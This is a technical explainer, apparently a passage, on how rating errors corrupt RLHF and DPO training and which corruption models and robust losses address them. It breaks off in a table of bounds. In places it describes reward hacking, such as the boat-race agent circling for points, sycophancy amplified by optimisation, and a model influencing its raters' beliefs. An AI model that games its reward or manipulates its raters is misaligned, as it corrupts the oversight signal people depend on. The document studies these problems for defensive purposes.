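# Formal models of corrupted human feedback, tested against how language models sway their raters

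## How human ratings become a training signal, and what can corrupt them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices go into a statistical model of what raters prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well on it. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. Its weak point is the rater, who may be a person or, often now, an AI system standing in for one. Raters misread, get tired and are swayed by a confident tone, and their mistakes enter the training along with their correct judgments.

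Theorists have studied how much damage those mistakes can do. They start with a corruption model, which is a formal assumption about how the ratings received differ from ratings that would reflect true quality. From that assumption they derive a guarantee, which is a proved bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The guarantee applies only when the assumption holds, and the assumptions differ a great deal from one theory to another.

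The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its three stages. Engineers first fine-tuned a text-completing model on roughly 10,000 examples so that it would answer a question instead of continuing the text. They then gathered comparisons on 33,000 prompts and trained a second model to predict the raters' choices. Finally, they trained the language model to score well with this second model on another 31,000 prompts. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and a growing share of the computing goes into tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training remains one component, used mostly for style and for judgments that no program can make. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, according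 to Lambert.

### From two answers to a score

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, numerical ratings, written critiques and comparisons as forms of human feedback. Reward models typically learn from comparisons, partly because comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

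A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. Interfaces often also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Developers usually discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred, so a rater who barely leaned towards an answer leaves the same label as one who was certain of it. Meta used the strength of preference in training its Llama 2 models, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

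To get from labels to scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being chosen if it leads by 1 point, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change these probabilities.

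The formula includes randomness, so raters who follow it perfectly will still sometimes pick the worse answer, most often when the two answers are close in quality. Corruption is whatever pushes choices away from the probabilities the formula gives based on the answers' true quality, so disagreement between raters isn't by itself evidence of it.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of a given answer to a given prompt. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss for each pair:

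loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the training step makes a much larger change toward reversing the order. A mislabelled pair looks exactly like the second case, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the rater was right. Over many labels on similar pairs, a sufficiently flexible model's predicted probabilities come to match the frequencies in the data. If raters pick one kind of answer three times in four, the fitted gap in scores is log 3, about 1.1, whether they picked it because it was better or longer.

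### From a score to a trained policy

The language model in training goes by the name of policy: for each prompt, it is a probability distribution over possible answers. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from the starting model:

maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. The KL divergence is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under that policy than under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if the policy often writes answers that the starting model would almost never write. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

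This objective has an exact solution, at least for an idealised policy that can assign any probabilities to its answers. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes two answers equally often and their scores are one point apart. At β = 1, the trained policy writes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. If β is low enough, a modest scoring error can therefore make the policy choose the overrated answer almost every time.

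Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the language model, scores them all and outputs the top one, without changing the model itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat β and N as two ways to control optimisation strength, since both shift probability towards highly scored answers. The two are only loosely equivalent. Best-of-N has a known divergence from the starting model of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 for a thousand draws and only 10 for sixty thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning diverges much further for a comparable gain, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

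Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They turned the exact solution around. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores also follow from the best policy: an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of its probability ratio (new policy over starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses nothing but score gaps within one prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

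loss = −log σ(β log ratio(chosen) − β log ratio(rejected))

DPO uses the same labels and the same formula, so it offers no protection against bad labels. A wrong label affects the policy directly, rather than through a learned score. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy being trained cannot influence its labels until developers collect a new batch on its answers.

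### True and observed reward

All of these methods optimise the ratings, which can differ from the true quality of an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave this distinction its standard formal definition. True reward is how good an outcome is, and observed reward is how good the feedback indicates it is. A corruption function takes the situation and the true reward, and returns the observed reward that the learning system receives. The paper illustrates this with an agent in a boat-racing game. The two rewards agree on most of the course, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high observed reward while it lost every race.

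For a language model, the situation is a prompt together with an answer, and the observed reward comes from human ratings, usually through a reward model. Everitt and colleagues stress that corrupted reward is harder to handle than ordinary noise. Repeated observations make a noisy signal reliable if it is right on average, but the boat's observed reward is wrong on every lap. They also point out that if any corruption function is possible, observed reward carries no information about true reward. Any analysis therefore has to assume some model of corruption, and the disagreement is over which one to use.

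The observed reward can diverge from the true reward even when the raters make no mistakes. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, so no label was wrong. They fitted smaller reward models to those labels and optimised against them. The observed reward kept climbing while the true reward rose and then fell. The whole gap came from fitting an imperfect model to limited data and then optimising against it too hard. The KL penalty did not fix this in their experiments, where it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

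Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how much improvement clean data can support. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. The budget should grow in step with log M, because optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The same law holds, with a worse constant in the lower bound, when raters choose with Bradley–Terry randomness. But the proof assumes that a label depends only on the true rewards of the two answers and chance, so it doesn't cover raters who favour flattery.

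### What goes wrong with ratings

Real raters give many reasons to doubt that assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mistakes, fatigue, a preference for longer answers, a preference for fluent wrong answers over true ones, and standards that drift over time. It also lists cases with no single right label, because one user may find an answer thorough while another finds it wordy.

Estimates of the share of noisy labels vary widely between preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong, they would be little better than coin tosses. The high estimates probably include honest differences of taste as well as errors, and counting suspicious labels cannot cleanly separate the two.

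Individual raters are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they rated. Some of those gaps may be legitimate, since the prompts were similar but not identical. The standard treatment models such variation as noise around one fixed preference, which averages out with enough labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a rival account in which changes in the rater's state shift the labels. The labels alone are not enough to determine which account is right.

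### Three questions that divide the corruption models

Four families of corruption model differ in what the error depends on, how much of the data it affects, and whether it changes as training changes the policy.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives a simple example of the random-noise family. A rater's choice first follows Bradley–Terry, and then the label flips with a fixed probability below one half, called the flip rate. (At one half, the labels would carry no information.) *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes much worse corruption, in which an attacker inspects the finished dataset and rewrites up to a fixed fraction of it, including both labels and answers. The attacker doesn't have to be real, because the assumption covers every pattern of error that fits within that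 fraction.

Shapira and colleagues study agreement bias, raters' tendency to prefer answers that endorse the belief stated or implied in the prompt. They locate it in pairs where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The last family is agent-influenced corruption, where how much error there is, or where it occurs, depends on what the trained system does. In the boat race, the corruption function never changes, but the agent's choices determine how much corruption it encounters. In a stronger version, a language model could change what its raters believe.

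| Family | What the error depends on | How much data it touches | Does it respond to training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Chance alone | Every label runs the same risk, set by the flip rate | No |
| Worst-case corruption (Mandal and colleagues) | Anything, including the rest of the dataset | At most the corrupted share | No, the damage precedes training |
| Stable agreement bias (Shapira and colleagues) | Whether an answer endorses the user's belief | Pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer | The bias does not, but optimisation amplifies its effect |
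| Agent-influenced corruption (Everitt and colleagues) | The situations or answers that the policy reaches | No constant share | Yes |

The families overlap. For instance, an agreement bias that corrupts few enough labels also counts as worst-case corruption. Real data could easily contain both random slips and a bias.

### A running example

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons. In 100 of them, a wrong answer that agrees with the user is paired with a correct answer that disagrees. For example, the user might have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and one answer confirms this while the other explains that it isn't. Raters choose the wrong answer in 60 of these 100 pairs. In the other 900 pairs, agreement with the user doesn't affect the choice, and raters make random errors in 45 (5%). Altogether, 105 of the 1,000 labels (10.5%) favour the worse answer.

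The numbers are invented, but the total error rate is not unusual compared with estimates for public datasets. A developer who checked a random sample of labels against the truth would find about one in ten wrong. From that figure alone, the developer could not tell that 60 of the 105 errors are in a tenth of the data, where the raters are wrong more often than right. If the developer trained on these labels and then collected 1,000 more comparisons on the new policy's answers, both the number of such pairs and the raters' error rate on them could change.

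## The view that rating errors are random noise

Some rating errors don't depend on the content of the answers. A rater may stop reading or click the wrong button. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models these errors by assuming that the rater is attentive with a fixed probability on every comparison, whatever the prompt and answers, and otherwise picks at random. Half of the random picks contradict the label a careful reading would have produced, so a rater who is attentive 60% of the time has a flip rate of 0.2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the flip rate for most real annotation between 0.05 and 0.2.

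This model is more convenient than the other families of corruption model because one number, the flip rate, describes all the damage. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it with one extra term in the training loss, and the remaining error shrinks as more labels are collected.

### What random flips do to the scores

Write ε for the flip rate and p for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B before any flip. The probability that the recorded label favours A is then:

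(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Suppose a rater prefers the better of two answers with probability p, and random error flips the label with probability ε. The label then favors the better answer with probability p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, which is above one half if p is above one half and ε is below one half. With enough labels on a pair, the better answer therefore still gets the majority.

Random flips shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose A leads B by 2 points, so that p is 0.88. At a flip rate of 0.2, A wins only 73% of the recorded labels, and a reward model will fit a gap of about 1. A true gap of 4 comes out as 1.3. No gap can come out above 1.39, because even a hopeless answer wins 20% of the labels. Since large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, no single rescaling can restore them all. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, the noisy labels imply gaps of about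 1 and 1, but only 1.3 between A and C, whereas Bradley–Terry requires that gap to be the sum of the other two, about 2.

### Why label smoothing leaves a bias

A popular remedy is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell brought to DPO in a 2023 note under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). It trains mostly on the label as given and a little on its reverse:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label as given) + ε × loss(label reversed)

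This sounds like the right hedge, but the averages tell against it. Let G be the loss on the correct label and R the loss on its reverse. Ordinary training on noisy labels has an average loss of (1 − ε)G + εR. With smoothing, an unflipped label contributes (1 − ε)G + εR and a flipped one contributes (1 − ε)R + εG. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives:

[(1 − ε)² + ε²] G + 2ε(1 − ε) R

At a flip rate of 0.2, that is 0.68G + 0.32R, compared with 0.8G + 0.2R with no remedy. On average, smoothing has the same effect as raising the flip rate from 0.2 to 0.32. Ordinary training shrinks the true gap of 2 points to 1, and smoothing shrinks it to about 0.56. Smoothing can still help with a small dataset, because it keeps the policy from becoming overconfident about individual labels, but collecting more labels won't remove the bias.

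### The robust DPO loss

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. To see which weights work, start from a loss with two unknowns:

a × loss(label as given) − b × loss(label reversed)

An unflipped label contributes aG − bR, and a flipped one contributes aR − bG. The average is:

[(1 − ε)a − εb] G + [εa − (1 − ε)b] R

Training on clean labels would give exactly G, so the first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. The second condition gives b = εa/(1 − ε). Putting that into the first gives the two weights:

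a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = ε/(1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 0.2, the weights are 4/3 and 1/3. With these weights, the loss on the noisy labels equals the clean loss on average for any policy, even though no one knows which labels flipped. The same weights work for fitting a reward model.

For DPO the formula simplifies further. Let m be the margin, meaning β times the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer's log ratios. The losses for a label and its reverse differ by exactly m, so the robust loss is

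−log σ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] × m

which is the ordinary DPO loss minus a multiple of a number that DPO computes anyway. That is the sense in which the correction is cheap.

However, when a label is flipped, robust DPO pushes the policy in the wrong direction harder than ordinary DPO does. Under ordinary DPO, a label stops affecting the policy once the policy strongly favors the response marked as better. The extra term in robust DPO never stops pushing, so the loss on a single label has no lower bound. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones and on having enough of both for the errors to cancel.

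In a first test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and the smoothed version 0.83.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) ran a harder test in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 general-purpose comparisons. They measured how often a reward model preferred its answers to those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels, so 50% means no loss. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 34.5%, smoothing 29.9% and robust DPO 40.0%, although the last two were given the true flip rate. Smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO, as the algebra predicts, while robust DPO's unbiased loss recovered about a third of the 15.5 points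 lost to the flips. This partial recovery is consistent with the theory, which guarantees full recovery only with more labels.

### From the loss to the bound

The guarantee determines how many more comparisons are needed. In outline, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones by the ratio of the loss's slope to its curvature.

Take the slope first. The robust loss is right on average, so with unlimited labels its slope at the best parameters would be zero. With n labels and d parameters, chance tilts it by an amount of order √(d/n). Curvature then determines how far this tilt moves the minimum: the lowest point of a steep bowl barely shifts, while that of a shallow bowl shifts a lot. If one leaves out the common divisor 1 − 2ε, which doesn't affect where the minimum lies, the robust loss is 1 − 2ε times as curved as the clean loss. Dividing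 slope by curvature gives a parameter error of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

The last step turns this into lost reward. Parameters that are close together give policies with a small KL divergence, a small KL divergence means similar answer probabilities, and similar probabilities mean similar average reward. The shortfall in true reward therefore has the same order, multiplied by constants for the largest possible reward, the KL penalty β and the variety of the starting model's answers. (The constant for β blows up if the penalty is either very weak or very strong.)

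To keep the bound fixed as ε rises, n must grow with 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

| Flip rate | Weight on the label as given | Weight subtracted for its reverse | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 100 times |

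At the flip rates that the *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls typical, buying enough extra labels to offset random errors is affordable. Raters with a flip rate of 0.2 are a better buy than flawless raters who cost three times as much per label. At a flip rate of 0.4, the argument for buying more labels looks much weaker.

### What the bound assumes

The developer has to know the flip rate, which must be below one half. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by trial. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1, although by one estimate 39% of the labels in that dataset are noisy. The two figures needn't conflict, because a label can favour the worse answer through ordinary Bradley–Terry randomness, without any flip. Separating flips from this randomness requires pairs where one answer is much better. A rater following Bradley–Terry would almost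 never choose the worse answer in such a pair, so nearly every wrong choice must be a flip. But this gives the flip rate only for easy pairs, and the model holds only if the rate is the same for hard ones.

Flips must also be independent of what the answers say. This assumption matters most, and it is harder to believe when the raters are AI models. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image-generating models, notes that labels produced by other models contain clear patterns of error rather than random mistakes.

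In simulations by Luo and colleagues, when labels were flipped at random, ordinary and robust DPO made the same error in the direction of the learned preferences, meaning the relative importance they gave to different features. Robust DPO's correction helped by restoring the size of the scores, which cut the overall error from 0.63 to 0.41. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to true quality, both methods' error in direction rose from 0.38 to 0.59. The correction again improved the size of the scores but not the direction, which makes sense because it applies the same two weights to every label and cannot detect that one kind of answer is overrated.

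The remaining assumptions concern the language model. The bound holds for a log-linear policy, in which an answer's log probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, plus a constant for each prompt. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. For a full neural network, the theorem contains an extra term that doesn't vanish no matter how many labels are collected, so it doesn't prove that more data solves the problem. The starting model's answers must also vary enough to cover every feature, because labels on those answers provide no information about features that never vary.

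In the running example, if the errors were random flips at a single rate, an overall error rate of 10.5% would require about 1.6 times as many labels. But raters err on 60% of pairs with a flattering wrong answer, which violates both conditions on the flips.

### Letting the flip rate vary between items

The smallest fix is to let each item have its own flip rate, as long as none exceeds a known limit below one half. Learning theorists call this Massart noise. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) places it between a single flip rate for all items and an adversary who may flip any small fraction of the labels. Massart noise can represent raters who err more often on long or technical answers, and the modeler doesn't have to identify those items in advance.

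Most of the theory concerns halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features and answer yes or no depending on the sign of the total. Under a log-linear policy, picking the better of two answers is such a rule, applied to the difference between their features. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for halfspaces that works for any distribution of items. Its error rate is at most slightly above the upper limit on the flip rates.

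That guarantee can be weak. Suppose raters flip 3% of labels on average but up to 40% on a few hard items. The true rule would disagree with 3% of the labels, but the algorithm guarantees only that its rule will disagree with at most slightly over 40%. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better in general, even when very few labels flip. Stronger guarantees exist for well-behaved data, such as items spread evenly over a sphere. All these guarantees bound the rate of wrong classifications, but they don't directly bound lost reward.

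The Massart noise model still excludes any item that raters get wrong more often than right. Taken literally, it also excludes near-ties, because Bradley–Terry raters choose the worse of two almost equal answers nearly half the time.

### Letting it vary between raters

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a different problem, in which several clinicians record the same facts about a patient but disagree, and nobody knows the true answer. Its model gives each observer a table of error rates. For preference labels, the table lists how often a rater answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each of the three possible true answers.

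The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current tables to compute how probable each possible truth is for every comparison, multiplying the relevant entries for all the raters who judged it and weighting by how common each truth is. Then it uses those probabilities to recount how often each rater was right, and updates the tables. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and a third who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds on A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9), or 1 to 4, so the procedure favors B even though most of the raters chose A.

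Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. Reliability averaged 0.65. Mistaking a tie for a preference counted as an error, so the remaining 0.35 is not a flip rate. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under a plain vote, and the researchers dropped these from training. They also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. With DPO, the combined method raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on a benchmark of hard prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. This is encouraging but limited evidence for per-rater tables.

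The approach needs several labels per comparison, which few public datasets have. It can represent careless raters and raters who favour whichever answer comes first. It does not account for item difficulty, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out. The related model GLAD does, but it assumes that errors are symmetric. More seriously, multiplying the table entries assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the true answer. If most raters fall for the same kind of wrong answer, the procedure will tend to treat their shared mistake as correct and underestimate the reliability of the few who avoided it.

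### Learning the flip rate from the answers

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, for the AAAI 2026 conference) uses a small logistic model to estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped. The estimate depends on the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the scores implied by the current policy. Training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy. Under Massart noise the flip probability stays below one half, but here the estimate can exceed one half, in which case training pushes the policy toward the answer that the label marks as worse.

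With 40% of labels flipped, Llama 3.1 8B trained by this method ordered 79% of clean test pairs correctly. The best competing method reached 67%, and robust DPO, at 64%, did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. However, the test favored the method, because Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a logistic model built on the same kinds of features, although they gave the learner only the lengths. In a smaller model trained without added flips, the method's win rate was almost the same as ordinary DPO's on one dataset and 1.7 percentage points higher on another.

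The policy is guaranteed to converge to the right answer if the flip model is correct, and the flip model is guaranteed to converge if the policy already predicts true preferences, so each guarantee depends on the other. The flip model is also limited by its features, which are averages and absolute differences and so have the same values whichever of the two answers is better. It can learn that raters often err when one answer is much longer, but not that they err by choosing the longer one, because that would require a high flip probability when the longer answer is worse and a low one when it is better.

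Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how reliably any method can identify individual bad labels. Suppose someone knows the true scores, sees one label, and thinks it equally likely to have flipped or not. The chance of guessing wrong is at least 1/(1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference between the true scores. This is 27% for a gap of 1 point and 5% for a gap of 3. Their own method, which reduces the weight of labels that the policy strongly contradicts, caught about 30% of the flips in the language-model test and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the other labels. Its win rate still held at 53–55% as flips rose from 10% to 30%. Since it also won 53% with no added flips, part of its advantage must come from something other than correcting those flips, perhaps from correcting errors already in the dataset.

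Any method that infers flips from the labels alone also cannot distinguish "A is better and raters seldom flip" from "B is better and raters usually flip", because the probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) stays the same if p becomes 1 − p and ε becomes 1 − ε. Luo and colleagues choose between the two by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which amounts to trusting the majority of labels.

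## The view that a limited share of ratings is corrupted in the worst way

Every correction method based on random noise needs a model of how raters go wrong, whether that is one flip rate, a rate per item or a table per rater. Worst-case models instead assume only that at most a certain share of the data is wrong. The developer imagines an adversary who corrupts that share as harmfully as possible, and looks for a training method that still does acceptably well. Such a method also works when the errors come from tired raters, biased raters or a bug in the labelling interface, provided that they stay within the assumed share.

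### What the adversary may do

Mandal and colleagues assume an attacker who reads the whole dataset before rewriting up to ηN of its N comparisons, where η (eta) is the corrupted share. They call this Huber contamination, but their attacker is stronger than the one in Peter Huber's 1964 model. In Huber's model, each data point comes from the true source with probability 1 − η and otherwise from a bad source that the adversary chose in advance. That adversary never sees the sample and can add bad data but cannot remove good data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use the name strong contamination for an attacker who inspects the sample and then replaces part of it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, apply that name to the same attacker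 on preference data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an adversary of intermediate strength, who must decide which samples to corrupt, and how, before seeing their values. Strong contamination also caps the number of bad points, while in Huber's model the number is random and averages ηN, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out.

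Suppose 10 of 1,000 comparisons concern drug doses, all with correct labels, and an adversary can corrupt 1% of the data. Huber's adversary can add about ten wrong labels on drug doses, so that correct and wrong labels are roughly tied. The strong attacker can instead find the ten original labels and reverse them all.

Rater error probably falls between these extremes. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies a model in which the inputs are clean and only the responses (here, the ratings) can be wrong, in a way that may depend on the inputs. This suits a developer who generated the answers and doubts only the ratings. Guarantees against the strong attacker also cover this case, though they may be looser than necessary.

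A developer may need to allow for fewer corrupted labels than there are wrong labels. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that strong contamination covers data from any source whose probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most η. Honest raters in the Bradley–Terry model sometimes choose the worse answer, so only wrong choices beyond the number expected from them count as corruption. In the running example, suppose unbiased raters would have chosen the flattering wrong answer in 10 of the 100 pairs. The actual raters chose it in 60, so 50 altered labels, or 5% of the data, would account for the bias.

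### An error that more data cannot remove

Enough labels recover the truth when flips are random, but not when corruption is worst-case. Diakonikolas and Kane show that this failure already occurs in Huber's weaker model. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time on one kind of pair, an attacker who reverses 5 of every 100 labels can make the data split evenly. The attacker could produce the same split by reversing the same share of labels if raters preferred B 55% of the time. The true score gap is 0.2 in A's favour in the first case and 0.2 in B's favour in the second, and no number of labels can distinguish the two cases.

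Error bounds in this field therefore tend to combine a sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, with a remainder that Kamath calls the cost of contamination. When the median of n measurements is used to estimate the centre of a bell curve, the total error is of order 1/√n + η. With 1% corruption (η = 0.01), the second term is larger beyond roughly 10,000 measurements, and collecting more reduces the error little.

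### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Trimmed maximum likelihood fits a reward model in the usual way but leaves out the least probable labels. It looks for a set of scores and a subset of (1 − η)N comparisons such that the scores make the labels in that subset as probable as possible. There are far too many subsets to try, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Start with every score at zero.
2. Compute the probability of each recorded label under the current scores, and set aside the share η with the lowest probabilities.
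3. Refit the scores to the remaining labels.
4. Go back to step 2 with the full dataset, and stop when a round improves the fit by less than η².

In the first round every label has probability one half, so the first cut is arbitrary. After that, a comparison dropped in one round can return in the next.

The procedure tends to remove the most harmful false labels first. A label that contradicts a 3-point lead has a probability of only 5%, so it is among the first it removes. A label that contradicts a 0.2-point lead has a probability of 45% and may well stay, but reversing a near-tie does less harm. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) formalized this intuition in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*. They proved that if the attacker changes only labels, the error in the fitted weights is of order η log(1/η) for two-way choices. No method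 can do better than order η. The alternation may miss the best subset, but they showed that any point where it stops is close enough to the true weights. Their proof requires η to be below a small constant, which they don't specify.

Trimming also discards honest labels that favor the worse answer. Suppose every pair has a true gap of 2 points, so that honest raters choose the worse answer 12% of the time. If no label is corrupt and the developer trims 5% anyway, all the discarded labels are honest votes for the worse answer, and the fitted gap rises to about 2.5. Trimming too little leaves corrupt labels in the data. Kamath notes that knowing η doesn't matter much for most estimation problems, but the algorithms of Mandal and colleagues take it as an input.

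An attacker who can rewrite answers can also tilt the whole fit with a few pairs that have extreme features, without making their labels look improbable. Before trimming, Mandal and colleagues therefore estimate how much the answers vary in each direction of feature space, rescale the features, and filter out comparisons that add too much variance. The filter works on groups because, with many features, harmful points may each look normal, but a group of them can shift the average only if it increases the variance in the direction of the shift. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either took time exponential in the number of dimensions or had an error that grew with that number.

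### Choosing a policy cautiously

Even after trimming, many sets of scores fit the data almost equally well. Mandal and colleagues keep every set whose average log-likelihood falls short of the trimmed fit's by no more than

margin = 6ηH√d + (2d/N) log(HN/δ)

Here d is the number of features, H is the number of steps in a conversation or task, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The second term vanishes as comparisons accumulate, but the first remains because it accounts for the corruption.

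They then choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all these scores, an approach called pessimism. Suppose one answer scores between 1.5 and 2 under every plausible set of scores, while another has a fitted score of 2.5 but could score anywhere from 0 to 4. Ordinary training favours the second answer, while pessimism favours the first. Comparisons give only differences between scores, so the method measures each policy against a fixed reference policy.

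Pessimism helps because optimisation seeks out overrated answers, and an attacker can overrate an answer most easily where the data are thin.

### Coverage and the bounds

Data are thin when they have poor coverage, meaning that the answers in the dataset differ too little in the features that matter to a good policy. The robust DPO bound already needed answers that vary in every feature. Worst-case corruption calls for more than a little variation, because if only 1% of the pairs differ in length, an attacker with a 1% budget can rewrite all of them. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) proves a similar point for regression. With no assumption on the inputs, an attacker who may alter both inputs and responses can make two opposite rules indistinguishable.

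Mandal and colleagues prove bounds under three conditions:

- Uniform coverage requires the two answers to differ in every direction of feature space, with an average squared difference of at least ξ (xi) when features have length at most 1.
- The relative condition number α compares the dataset with pairs involving a target policy's answers. In no direction may those pairs vary more than α times as much as the dataset does, so directions that the target never uses can be missing.
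- The generalised coverage ratio ν (nu) concerns only the target policy's average features, and it is small when the dataset covers that one average well. The bound that uses it also assumes a finite α.

For a single-turn answer, H is 1 and the bounds simplify. The last column compares corrupted shares of 1% and 0.01%, with δ at 5%.

| Coverage condition | Lost true reward, up to constants and logarithms | Gain from 100 times less corruption |
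|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (√d/ξ) × η × e^(2 + √log(1/(2δη))) | Bound shrinks about 47 times |
| Relative condition number | dκ√(αη) + d^(3/4) × (αη)^(1/4) | Bound shrinks 3 to 10 times |
| Generalised coverage ratio | νκ × d^(3/2) × √η | Bound shrinks 10 times |

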